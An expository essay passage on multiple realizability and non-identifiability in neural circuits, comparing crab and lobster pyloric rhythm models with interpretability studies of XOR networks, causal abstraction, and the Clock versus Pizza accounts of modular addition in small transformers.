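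If the behaviour is "gives the absolute value of numbers between −10 and 10", it has two realizers. Outside that range, the networks' outputs differ. For x = 12, the first outputs 12 and the second outputs 14. Networks related by a weight symmetry would give the same output for every input.

### Many circuits for one rhythm

Biologists speak of degeneracy when different structures or processes produce the same result. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) gives the genetic code as the classic example, since several three-letter sequences can specify the same amino acid.

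In neuroscience, much of the evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that drives stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Some of its neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three sets of cells fire in bursts in a fixed order. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits the other cells. As the inhibition wears off, the LP neuron fires, followed by the PY neurons.

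Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely the parts of this circuit have to be tuned. They built a computer model with three neurons, one for each set, and seven synapses (the connections between neurons). They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like cells that experimenters had recorded. Each synapse could take five or six strengths, from zero to a level strong enough to more or less dictate the receiving cell's voltage. They then simulated every combination:

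5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of these, or 4,047,375 circuits, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on 15 measurements from recordings of 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed only if all 15 of its measurements were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Of the original circuits, 452,516 passed, or 2.2%. They included all 150 combinations of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses still covered the full range of strengths. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in the real animal.

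Bechtel and Mundale argued that multiple realization comes from describing functions more coarsely than mechanisms. If so, the variety of mechanisms should disappear as the function is described more precisely. Prinz and colleagues tested whether it does by choosing three model circuits and collecting others that differed from each by less than 10% on all 15 measurements. The groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and within them the strength of most synapses still varied over the whole range. The variety did shrink in one respect, because fast, medium and slow rhythms needed different pacemakers.

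It is less clear that each of these circuits is a different realizer. Prinz and colleagues varied the strengths of synapses and the properties of cells within a single wiring plan, though they write of disparate "mechanisms". A synapse that is three times stronger may be just normal variation within a kind, which Polger and Shapiro's fourth condition excludes from multiple realization. A synapse with a strength of zero is harder to dismiss as normal variation, because that circuit lacks a connection that the others have.

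Degeneracy and multiple realizability overlap but are not the same. Biologists use "degeneracy" for structural differences of any size, whereas philosophers ask whether the difference is relevant to how the system performs the function. Degeneracy also requires that the different structures actually exist in organisms, not just that they could. It can occur within a single organism, where it is not sharply distinct from redundancy, in which more than one part or route can do the same job.

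Marder (2018) reports in a keynote abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* that many properties important to this circuit differ two- to sixfold between individual animals.

This creates a problem for the common practice of averaging over subjects. Bernard imagines an imprecise machine for finding the square root of 4, which sometimes gives about 2 and sometimes about −2. Both answers are correct, but their average is close to zero, which is wrong. Similarly, a drug that blocks one type of current might reduce the rhythm on average across a group of animals but have no effect on some of them. A researcher who ablated the same component in 20 separately trained networks and reported only the average effect could miss similar differences between the networks.

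### Alike in normal conditions, different in the heat

Crabs and lobsters in the North Atlantic live in water that ranges from below 4°C to above 25°C. Heat speeds up some processes in a neuron much more than others, which could disrupt the pyloric rhythm. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments on crabs in which warming sped up the rhythm, but the cells kept their order and relative timing. At higher temperatures the rhythm broke down, or "crashed". Circuits from different crabs responded alike to warming in the normal range but crashed in different ways.

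The same thing happens in the pacemaker alone. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated it with drugs and warmed it from 7°C to 31°C. Up to about 23°C, it behaved as it does in the intact circuit. Above that, some pacemakers sped up, some slowed down and many stopped, apparently in two distinct ways.

The different crashes are good evidence that the circuits were never identical. They are weaker evidence of different mechanisms, because small quantitative differences between circuits with the same mechanism can have large effects near a breaking point.

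Simulations can help here because they show what every part is doing. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built 36 models that all kept the pyloric rhythm going from 10°C to 25°C. Above 25°C, some models fell silent and others fired irregularly. Alonso and Marder found that the electrical currents active in the cells when the rhythm broke down differed between models.

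Differences also appeared at temperatures where the rhythm was normal. In one model, a potassium current called the A current contributed heavily to ending each burst at 10°C. As the temperature rose, a calcium-dependent potassium current gradually took over this role, and it was dominant by 25°C. The rhythm kept its pattern throughout. A single circuit can therefore change how it produces a behaviour while the behaviour stays much the same.

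The effect of removing a current therefore depended on the temperature. In one model, removing the calcium-dependent current slowed the rhythm at 10°C but silenced the circuit at 25°C. In another, removing the A current badly disrupted the rhythm at 10°C but left it nearly normal at 25°C. For most types of current, about half of the 36 models responded to the removal in qualitatively different ways at the two temperatures. An experimenter who worked only at 10°C would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which currents the circuit needs at 25°C. Similarly, ablating a component of a language model on a single set of prompts could mislead researchers about whether the model needs that component on other prompts.

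Disturbing a circuit can also give a researcher information about its properties that its normal output does not. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, simulated 7,690 circuits, each made of two neurons that fire alternately. The circuits had similar outputs until the researchers strengthened or weakened one of the currents. For some of these changes, knowing a few of a circuit's properties was enough to predict its response.

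Without such disturbances, many settings remain possible. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, argue that modellers should look for all the settings that fit their data, not only the best one. They trained an artificial neural network on simulations to find this range, and applied it to the pyloric rhythm among other examples. A particular lobster has only one of these settings at any moment, but the recording is also consistent with the others.

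### Several explanations of one network

Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when the data cannot determine its parameters. If y = abx, for example, no amount of data on x and y can determine a and b separately, only their product.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this problem persists in artificial networks, even though researchers can read every weight and record every activation. They counted how many explanations of one behaviour in one trained network met the standards that interpretability researchers use.

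An explanation, in their sense, specifies *where* the computation happens, meaning which neurons and connections take part, and *what* algorithm they carry out. Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they specify different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. XOR can be computed from simpler logical operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

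The researchers tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR perfectly. Eighty-five did. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, a simple operation such as "and" or "or", consistently with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network.

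A neuron can be read as different logic gates, depending on the threshold above which a researcher counts its activation as 1. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from a second XOR network. In that circuit, one neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. With a threshold of 0.777, the neuron computes "the inputs are not both 1". With a threshold of 0.987, it computes "exactly one input is 1", which is already XOR, the function the whole network computes. The activations alone give no reason to prefer either threshold.

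However, some of the readings barely conflict. In two of them, this neuron has the same dividing line but is read as an "or" gate in one and as a gate that copies its first input in the other. These gates differ only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, which can never happen in this circuit because the first input means "not both are 1" and the second means "neither is 1". The totals therefore overstate how many substantially different explanations exist.

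If two of the 85 circuits are in separate parts of the network and can each compute XOR alone, both explanations may be true, and the network has a spare. Testing a circuit in isolation shows that it can produce the behaviour, but not whether the full network depends on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, which also requires researchers to justify leaving out the other parts, for example by ablating them in the full network and checking that the behaviour survives.

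A larger network seems unlikely to remove the problem. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has exhaustively counted the circuits in a language model, because there are far too many possible circuits to check.

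### Does the network run this algorithm?

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The usual test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which concerns when a simple causal description faithfully summarises a more detailed one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain the theory with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is "yes" for two circles and two stars, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a triangle.

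An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables.

1. B₁ records whether the first two objects are the same.
2. B₂ records whether the last two are the same.
3. The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

To show that a network uses this algorithm, a researcher needs a map from activations to values of B₁ and B₂. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two objects. Both activations are zero when the objects are the same, and only one is zero when they differ. The map therefore sets B₁ to "same" whenever the activations are equal.

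The activations might match B₁ without having any effect on the answer, so the researcher has to intervene. This works like activation patching, except that the researcher also makes the same swap in the algorithm. Suppose the network is processing the objects 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The researcher replaces the activations of the two neurons with those from another input, 1, 0, 0, 0, whose first pair doesn't match. In the algorithm, the same swap changes B₁ to "different". Both pairs now count as different, so the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". If the network's answer also becomes "yes", the network passes this trial.

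With four inputs that can each be 0 or 1, there are 16 possible inputs and 256 ways to pair an original input with a donor. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. A perfect score is 1. In the general theory, the requirement is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates the interventions. The equation means that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

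Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the hand-built one. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier trained a network on the puzzle and could not match the algorithm's variables to any sets of neurons. They found a match once they allowed the map to rotate the space of activations. After a rotation, a variable no longer needs its own neurons and can correspond to a combination of activations, such as the sum of two neurons' activations.

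More than one explanation of a network can get a perfect score. When Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR on their first network, both scored 1, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. The median number of fits rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one fit.

### When the map does the work

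The more freedom a researcher has in choosing the map, the easier the test is to pass. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, with no restrictions on the map, the test is almost impossible to fail. According to Geiger and colleagues, the theorem covers any network that solves the task, is large enough to fit the algorithm and, roughly speaking, loses no information from one layer to the next. For any such network and *any* algorithm that solves the task, some map gives a perfect match.

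An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how a map can create a match. A circuit for the puzzle has two intermediate variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first two objects are the same. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the circuit outputs it. No variable records whether the last two objects are the same, but a researcher can infer this from D₁ and D₂. If the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the last pair must match too. A researcher using a map that includes this inference will find B₂ in the circuit, although the map itself makes the comparison.

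The interventions also become strange, because setting B₁ to "different" in this circuit means partly rebuilding it. The researcher must change the value of D₁ and also replace the rule that computes D₂ with one that looks only at the last two objects.

Putnam and John Searle had argued decades earlier that early theories of computation made it too easy for a physical object to count as running a program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it applies even when the test for running a program requires those causal relations.

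The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding such maps, even when they used multilayer neural networks to learn them. Still, if every algorithm for the task can score 1, we can't tell from a score of 1 alone which algorithm the network uses.

Geiger and colleagues respond by separating whether the network implements the algorithm from whether the algorithm *explains* what the network does. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm under any map at all, because a researcher could, at least in principle, use the map to control the network through the algorithm's variables. Explanation requires more, because researchers almost never want to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. They also want to know what the network will do with new inputs or after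 more training.

If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, they should also be able to solve a version with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A contrived map doesn't support this kind of prediction, because it translates states the network has already been in and nothing ensures that it will translate new ones correctly. Geiger and colleagues therefore want maps that use representations "native to how the system works". They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

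This is a reasonable reply, but it leaves researchers without a rule for choosing maps. They usually choose linear ones, and Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map. But small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can store the sequence in a form that no linear map captures. Researchers could therefore miss a real mechanism if they ban non-linear maps, but every algorithm would fit if they allowed any non-linear map. For now, the best check on a map is to test it on inputs that were not used to choose it.

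That check is not always available. XOR has only four inputs, and all the surviving explanations get all four right. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter if several explanations survive, as long as they help predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

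Rival explanations of one network matter to anyone who wants to show that a behaviour is multiply realized. Suppose one team explains a network with one algorithm, and another team explains a second network with a different algorithm. The networks may still work in the same way, because each algorithm might fit both. The teams should test each algorithm on both networks, using the same kind of map between algorithm and network, before they conclude that the mechanisms differ. A shared algorithm is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism if the map was flexible enough to fit almost anything.

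| Notion | What varies | What stays fixed | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple realizability | The kind of mechanism | The behaviour, for stated inputs and a stated metric | Ablating or patching corresponding parts has different effects in the two systems, and the difference is greater than normal variation |
| Weight symmetry | The order or scale of the weights | Every step of the computation, and the output for every input | Reordering or rescaling one network's weights produces the other's |
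| Biological degeneracy | The structures involved or their properties, between organisms or within one | The function, in normal conditions | Measurements show different parts behind similar outputs; heat or a blocked current may then affect the circuits differently |
| Non-identifiability | The explanation | The network and the standards for a good explanation | Conflicting explanations pass the same tests on one network; a new input or intervention on which their predictions differ could decide between them |

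## Modular addition: two algorithms or one?

In modular addition, the total starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, for example, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). A small modulus allows only a few thousand possible inputs, so researchers can test two networks on all of them, confirm that the answers match, and then debate only the mechanisms.

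In 2023, one team worked out how a small transformer does modular addition, and another found what looked like a different algorithm in a slightly altered transformer. In 2025, a third team re-examined the second team's trained networks and concluded that both used the same algorithm.

### The Clock adds angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and learned to answer the rest only much later, a delay known as grokking.

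They found that the network places each number on a circle. For a modulus p, the number a sits at

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency, which sets the spacing between neighbouring numbers. With p = 12 and k = 1, the circle is an ordinary clock face with the numbers 30° apart. The network then does three things.

1. It places a and b on the circle.
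2. It finds the point whose angle is the sum of their angles, using the identities

 cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

 sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

3. It gives each possible answer c the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

For 10 + 3 (mod 12), the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

A single circle barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The trained network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. A wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle will be far from it on others.

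A sum of five cosines of this form explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the logits, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose considerably. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. These results are good evidence that the network as a whole computes these cosines, but weaker evidence about which layer does the multiplying in step 2.

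### The Pizza averages points

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and asked whether a transformer would still learn it without normal attention. Step 2 multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention is well suited to this because a head multiplies the vectors it copies by its attention shares, and both can depend on the input. An MLP with ReLU neurons cannot multiply two inputs directly.

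Two kinds of one-layer transformer learned to add modulo 59 with perfect accuracy. Model B had standard attention, while Model A had constant attention, so its heads gave every position the same weight whatever the input.

Model A also placed numbers on circles, but it seemed to use the midpoint between the two numbers:

midpoint = (E_a + E_b) / 2

On a clock face, 10 is at (0.50, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1). Their midpoint, (0.25, 0.07), is at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1.

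All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is also at 15°, while the midpoint of 5 and 8 is on the other side of the centre, at 195°. Doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza.

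A network can double an angle without multiplying anything, because for any angle t

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as in the small network described earlier. The approximation is rough (at 15°, the left side is 0.71 and the right side is 0.87), and Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version in the trained network. The resulting logit for each answer c is

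|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends on how far apart a and b are. The second is the Clock's logit. This distance is 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 12 + 1, so the Pizza's logit for the same answer is almost four times as high for 12 + 1, whereas the Clock would give both sums the same logit.

This factor is also the Pizza algorithm's weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are directly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle to double. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a network with only this circle could not distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the correct answers are 8 and 10.

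A second circle can help. The modulus, 59, is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite on any circle. But numbers that differ by 10 are nearly opposite on the circle with k = 3, because 3 × 10 = 30 is about half of 59. On the circle with k = 17, they are only about 43° apart. Model A used both of these circles and a third with k = 44.

### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

The formulas predict different responses to small changes in the inputs. In the Pizza, the network starts by adding E_a and E_b, so a small change to either should affect the logits in about the same way. In the Clock, the effect of changing E_a depends on E_b, because the network multiplies them. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similar the two effects are, and equals 100% if they always match.

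*Distance irrelevance* tests whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. The researcher groups all the questions by a − b, finds how much the correct logit varies within each group, and divides the average by the variation over all questions:

distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation within groups) / (overall standard deviation)

A value near 0 means the difference between the inputs largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues typically found values below 0.4 for the Pizza and above 0.4 for the Clock.

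They also modified the trained networks by deleting everything from the number embeddings except one or more circles, which they called circle isolation.

| Measurement | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (standard attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every question wrong at certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits for each isolated circle, and the Clock formula about 75%.

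Model B fit the Clock less closely. With one circle isolated, the model's correct logits varied with a + b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suggested that the network added the angles accurately but read off the answer imperfectly.

They then trained networks between the two extremes by mixing normal and constant attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

M is the normal attention pattern, J is a pattern in which every entry is 1, and α is the attention rate. Networks with a low α tended to look like the Pizza on both measures, and those with a high α tended to look like the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. In wider networks the change came at a higher α, perhaps because widening a network strengthens its MLP more than its attention. Some networks fell in between, and Zhong and colleagues suggested that these might use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza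 on others.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and about 12% or fewer of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met the researchers' strict standard for a circle. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later work.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

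In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

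A circle can supply this kind of information. With p = 12 and k = 3, consecutive numbers are 90° apart, so 1, 5 and 9 land on the same point. The answer's position on this circle gives its remainder when divided by 4. With k = 4, the numbers 1, 4, 7 and 10 share a point, and the answer's position gives its remainder when divided by 3. Mathematicians call each of these sets a coset.

When the modulus is a prime such as 59, no two numbers coincide on any of the circles, but some come close. At frequency k = 17, numbers that differ by 7 are next to each other, because 17 × 7 = 119, 1 more than a multiple of 59. A neuron that responds most strongly to 0 will also respond to 7, 14, 52 and 45. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and several frequencies together identify a single number.

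They prove that a network doesn't need many frequencies for this. For a modulus n, suppose the network chooses m frequencies at random and adds up their cosines. The correct answer then scores m, and with probability at least ρ it beats every wrong answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59, and nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. In experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in both of Zhong and colleagues' architectures and in MLPs.

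The account also makes a claim about single neurons. McCracken and colleagues found that the input to a neuron in the first MLP layer, before the ReLU, is usually close to

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

where the phases φ_L and φ_R determine which values of a and b the neuron responds to most. They call this a simple neuron. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace the real first-layer neurons with simple ones and keep the network's accuracy.

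Nanda and colleagues fitted neurons with formulas that included products such as cos wa cos wb. They fitted the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, whereas McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two cosines creates such products, so both descriptions can be correct despite the apparent conflict. If both are, the MLP does much of the multiplying that Zhong and colleagues attributed to attention.

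The Clock and the Pizza may still differ at a more detailed level. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that allows different implementations, and compare it to a search procedure that one programmer writes with a queue and another with a linked list. They also describe earlier findings as different *realizations* of the template. A philosopher could accept their whole account and still say that modular addition is multiply realized.

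### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the networks also match at this more detailed level. Their argument starts with a theorem about all the first-layer neurons that share one frequency. The theorem rests on three main assumptions.

1. Every one of these neurons is a simple neuron.
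2. The phases φ_L and φ_R follow the same probability distribution, which is plausible because a + b equals b + a.
3. The phases vary over a continuous range, so the neurons don't all share a few fixed values.

Suppose first that the two phases are equal within each neuron, and call their shared value φ. The neuron's input is then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

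The inputs a and b appear only in the two brackets, which are the coordinates of E_a + E_b, or twice the Pizza's midpoint. However many neurons the group has, their only information about a and b is a position on a flat disc. If the phases are not equal, the neurons jointly receive cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These describe a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps a and b separate.

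The Clock's circle, on which all pairs with the same sum share a point, cannot occur in either case. The first assumption accounts for most of this result, because a simple neuron adds a term for a to a term for b, and no combination of such sums contains the products that the Clock needs. The case against the Clock therefore depends mainly on how closely real neurons match the formula.

To test this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, they took a group of first-layer neurons with the same frequency and looked for the directions in which the neurons' inputs varied most. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a Pizza disc, which nobody had reported in a Clock network before.

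They also trained 703 networks of each of four types: the two transformers and two MLPs. One MLP adds E_a and E_b before its first layer, so it has to start with the disc. The other receives them concatenated, and it learned the torus. For each neuron, the researchers recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If the neuron's phases are equal, a and b should be equal too.

In both transformers, the supposed Clock and Pizza networks, most neurons peaked where a and b were equal or close. The researchers compared the patterns using a measure of the gap between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical. The gap was 0.02 or 0.03 between the transformers, depending on how the researchers located each neuron's peak, and 0.26 or 0.29 between the two MLPs, which receive their inputs in different ways. By this measure, the transformers are much more alike than the MLPs.

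### What the rebuttal leaves standing

The disc is strong evidence against the claim that attention in Model B does all the multiplication before the MLP. It doesn't show that the two transformers work identically.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated Zhong and colleagues' two measurements on their own networks. The transformers with standard attention covered a wide range on both and overlapped with the constant-attention ones, so a network's type can't always be identified from either measurement. This weakens the idea of a clean division, but the distributions were still clearly different, with a gap of 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label the larger gap "very strong" in their table, although they describe the two transformers in their text as very close on every measure.

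The same text concludes that both transformers are far from vector addition. This is surprising because adding E_a and E_b produces the disc. One explanation is that the disc describes what enters the first MLP layer, while Zhong and colleagues' measurements also reflect everything the network does afterwards.

The circle isolation result is harder to explain away. If Model B's first layer received only the disc, its accuracy on a single circle should drop for nearly opposite numbers, as Model A's did. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b, so the model probably has some other source of information about these pairs.

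There are two plausible sources. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons in transformers with standard attention contain a term that depends directly on a + b, as in the Clock, and conclude that attention acts as a weak non-linearity. They also found that the phases in both transformers are close but not always equal. Under the theorem, even a small mismatch turns the disc into a very flattened torus, which keeps opposite pairs apart. Researchers could test these explanations by removing the neurons with a Clock-like term from Model B, isolating one circle, and checking whether opposite pairs now cause errors.

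Most of the Clock account also holds. The logits of both networks contain cos(w(a + b − c)), which Nanda and colleagues measured most directly. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter summary of the work, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues say that both architectures have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits. On this view, the Pizza and the Clock, which Zhong and colleagues took for rival algorithms, are largely two stages of one computation.

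### A parallel dispute over permutations

Researchers have had a similar argument about networks that combine permutations, or ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and the network has to predict which single permutation has the same effect as applying two given permutations in turn. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) notes that the test questions use new pairs of permutations already seen in training, so a network can answer them only by learning the rule.

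Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that extends the Clock to permutations and many other operations. The network turns permutations a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each possible answer c the logit

tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is highest when c is correct, because c⁻¹ then undoes ab and the product is the identity matrix. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation and the formula reduces to 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's logit. In the network they studied most closely, two such sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

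Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same architecture and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) but reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that detect simple facts about the resulting permutation, such as whether object 1 ends up in place 5. This happens only if the second permutation moves object 1 to place 5 from wherever the first put it. In a typical neuron, each place has a different number: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The first permutation contributes the number for the place where it puts object 1, and the second contributes the negative of the number for the place whose object it moves to place 5. The contributions cancel only when the two places match. If both are place 2, for example, the contributions are 2 and −2. Enough checks of this kind identify the resulting permutation.

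Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100% because the two still cancelled. Replacing every ReLU with an absolute value greatly reduced the loss, as expected if all that matters is whether the sum is zero. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of 1-by-1 matrices.

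The two teams explained the same kind of network in different ways, so their dispute is, at least to begin with, about non-identifiability rather than different kinds of network using different mechanisms.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons fit together. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found also permute a small set of vectors. For five objects, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation of the objects rearranges the vectors in the same way. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, which explains both why its weights come from one set of matrices and why it responds identically to all the permutations in a coset.

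Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by trying to turn it into a proof of the network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, calculates the margin by which its correct answers beat the alternatives, and checks whether the real network is close enough to give the same answers. A good explanation should lead to a proof of high accuracy that takes less time than testing all 14,400 input pairs.

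They applied this test to 100 networks. The coset explanation gave no accuracy guarantee for any of them. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, and checking took about a third as long as trying every pair. It gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks. In many of these, they found specific departures from their explanation, such as missing pairs of vectors. Some of these networks also had higher loss and larger weights, so they may have learned the same mechanism imperfectly rather than learned a different one.

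A failed proof doesn't show that an explanation is false, since the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues also applied Stander and colleagues' interventions to a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and the results were in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have counted against the coset account, their results support it only weakly. This also affects the argument of McCracken and colleagues, who cite the coset account as evidence that networks handle permutations and modular addition in a similar way.

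### How much detail the comparison needs

Whether modular addition has one realizer or several depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. On a coarse description, the networks place numbers on several circles, combine the evidence from each circle, and output the answer that fits best. Both of Zhong and colleagues' transformers and both of the MLPs fit this description. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, also adds by combining periodic features when the numbers are pictures. At this level of description there is one algorithm, and it is detailed enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus.

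At the finest grain, two runs that differ only in their seeds may choose different frequencies, but that is normal variation within one mechanism.

The interesting disagreement is about the level in between, which is how a network first combines a and b. At this level, the two MLPs are better candidates for different mechanisms than the two transformers. A torus keeps information about opposite numbers that a disc loses. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened torus and count both as one family, which is mathematically correct. But the difference affects how the networks produce their answers. If a researcher removes all but one circle, an MLP with a disc should fail on opposite pairs, while an MLP with a torus should not. By the conditions discussed earlier, this is a reasonable case of two realizers.

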